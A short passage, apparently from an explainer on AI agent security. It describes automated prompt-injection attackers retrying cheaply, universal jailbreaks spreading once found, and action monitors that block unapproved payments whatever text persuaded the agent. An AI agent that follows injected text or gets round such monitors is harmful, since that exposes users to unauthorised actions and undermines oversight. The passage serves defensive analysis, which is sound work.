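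The benefit depends on who is attacking and how. A program that writes its own injections can easily make seven more attempts, especially if the attacker can practice on a private account with the same product. A universal jailbreak can also spread, so one person's 100 hours of work may help everyone who learns of it.

Some protections do not weaken as an attacker makes more attempts. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on a listed set of actions without error, provided it can check every action beforehand and stop it. For example, it could block every payment the user has not approved, whatever text persuaded the agent to try it.
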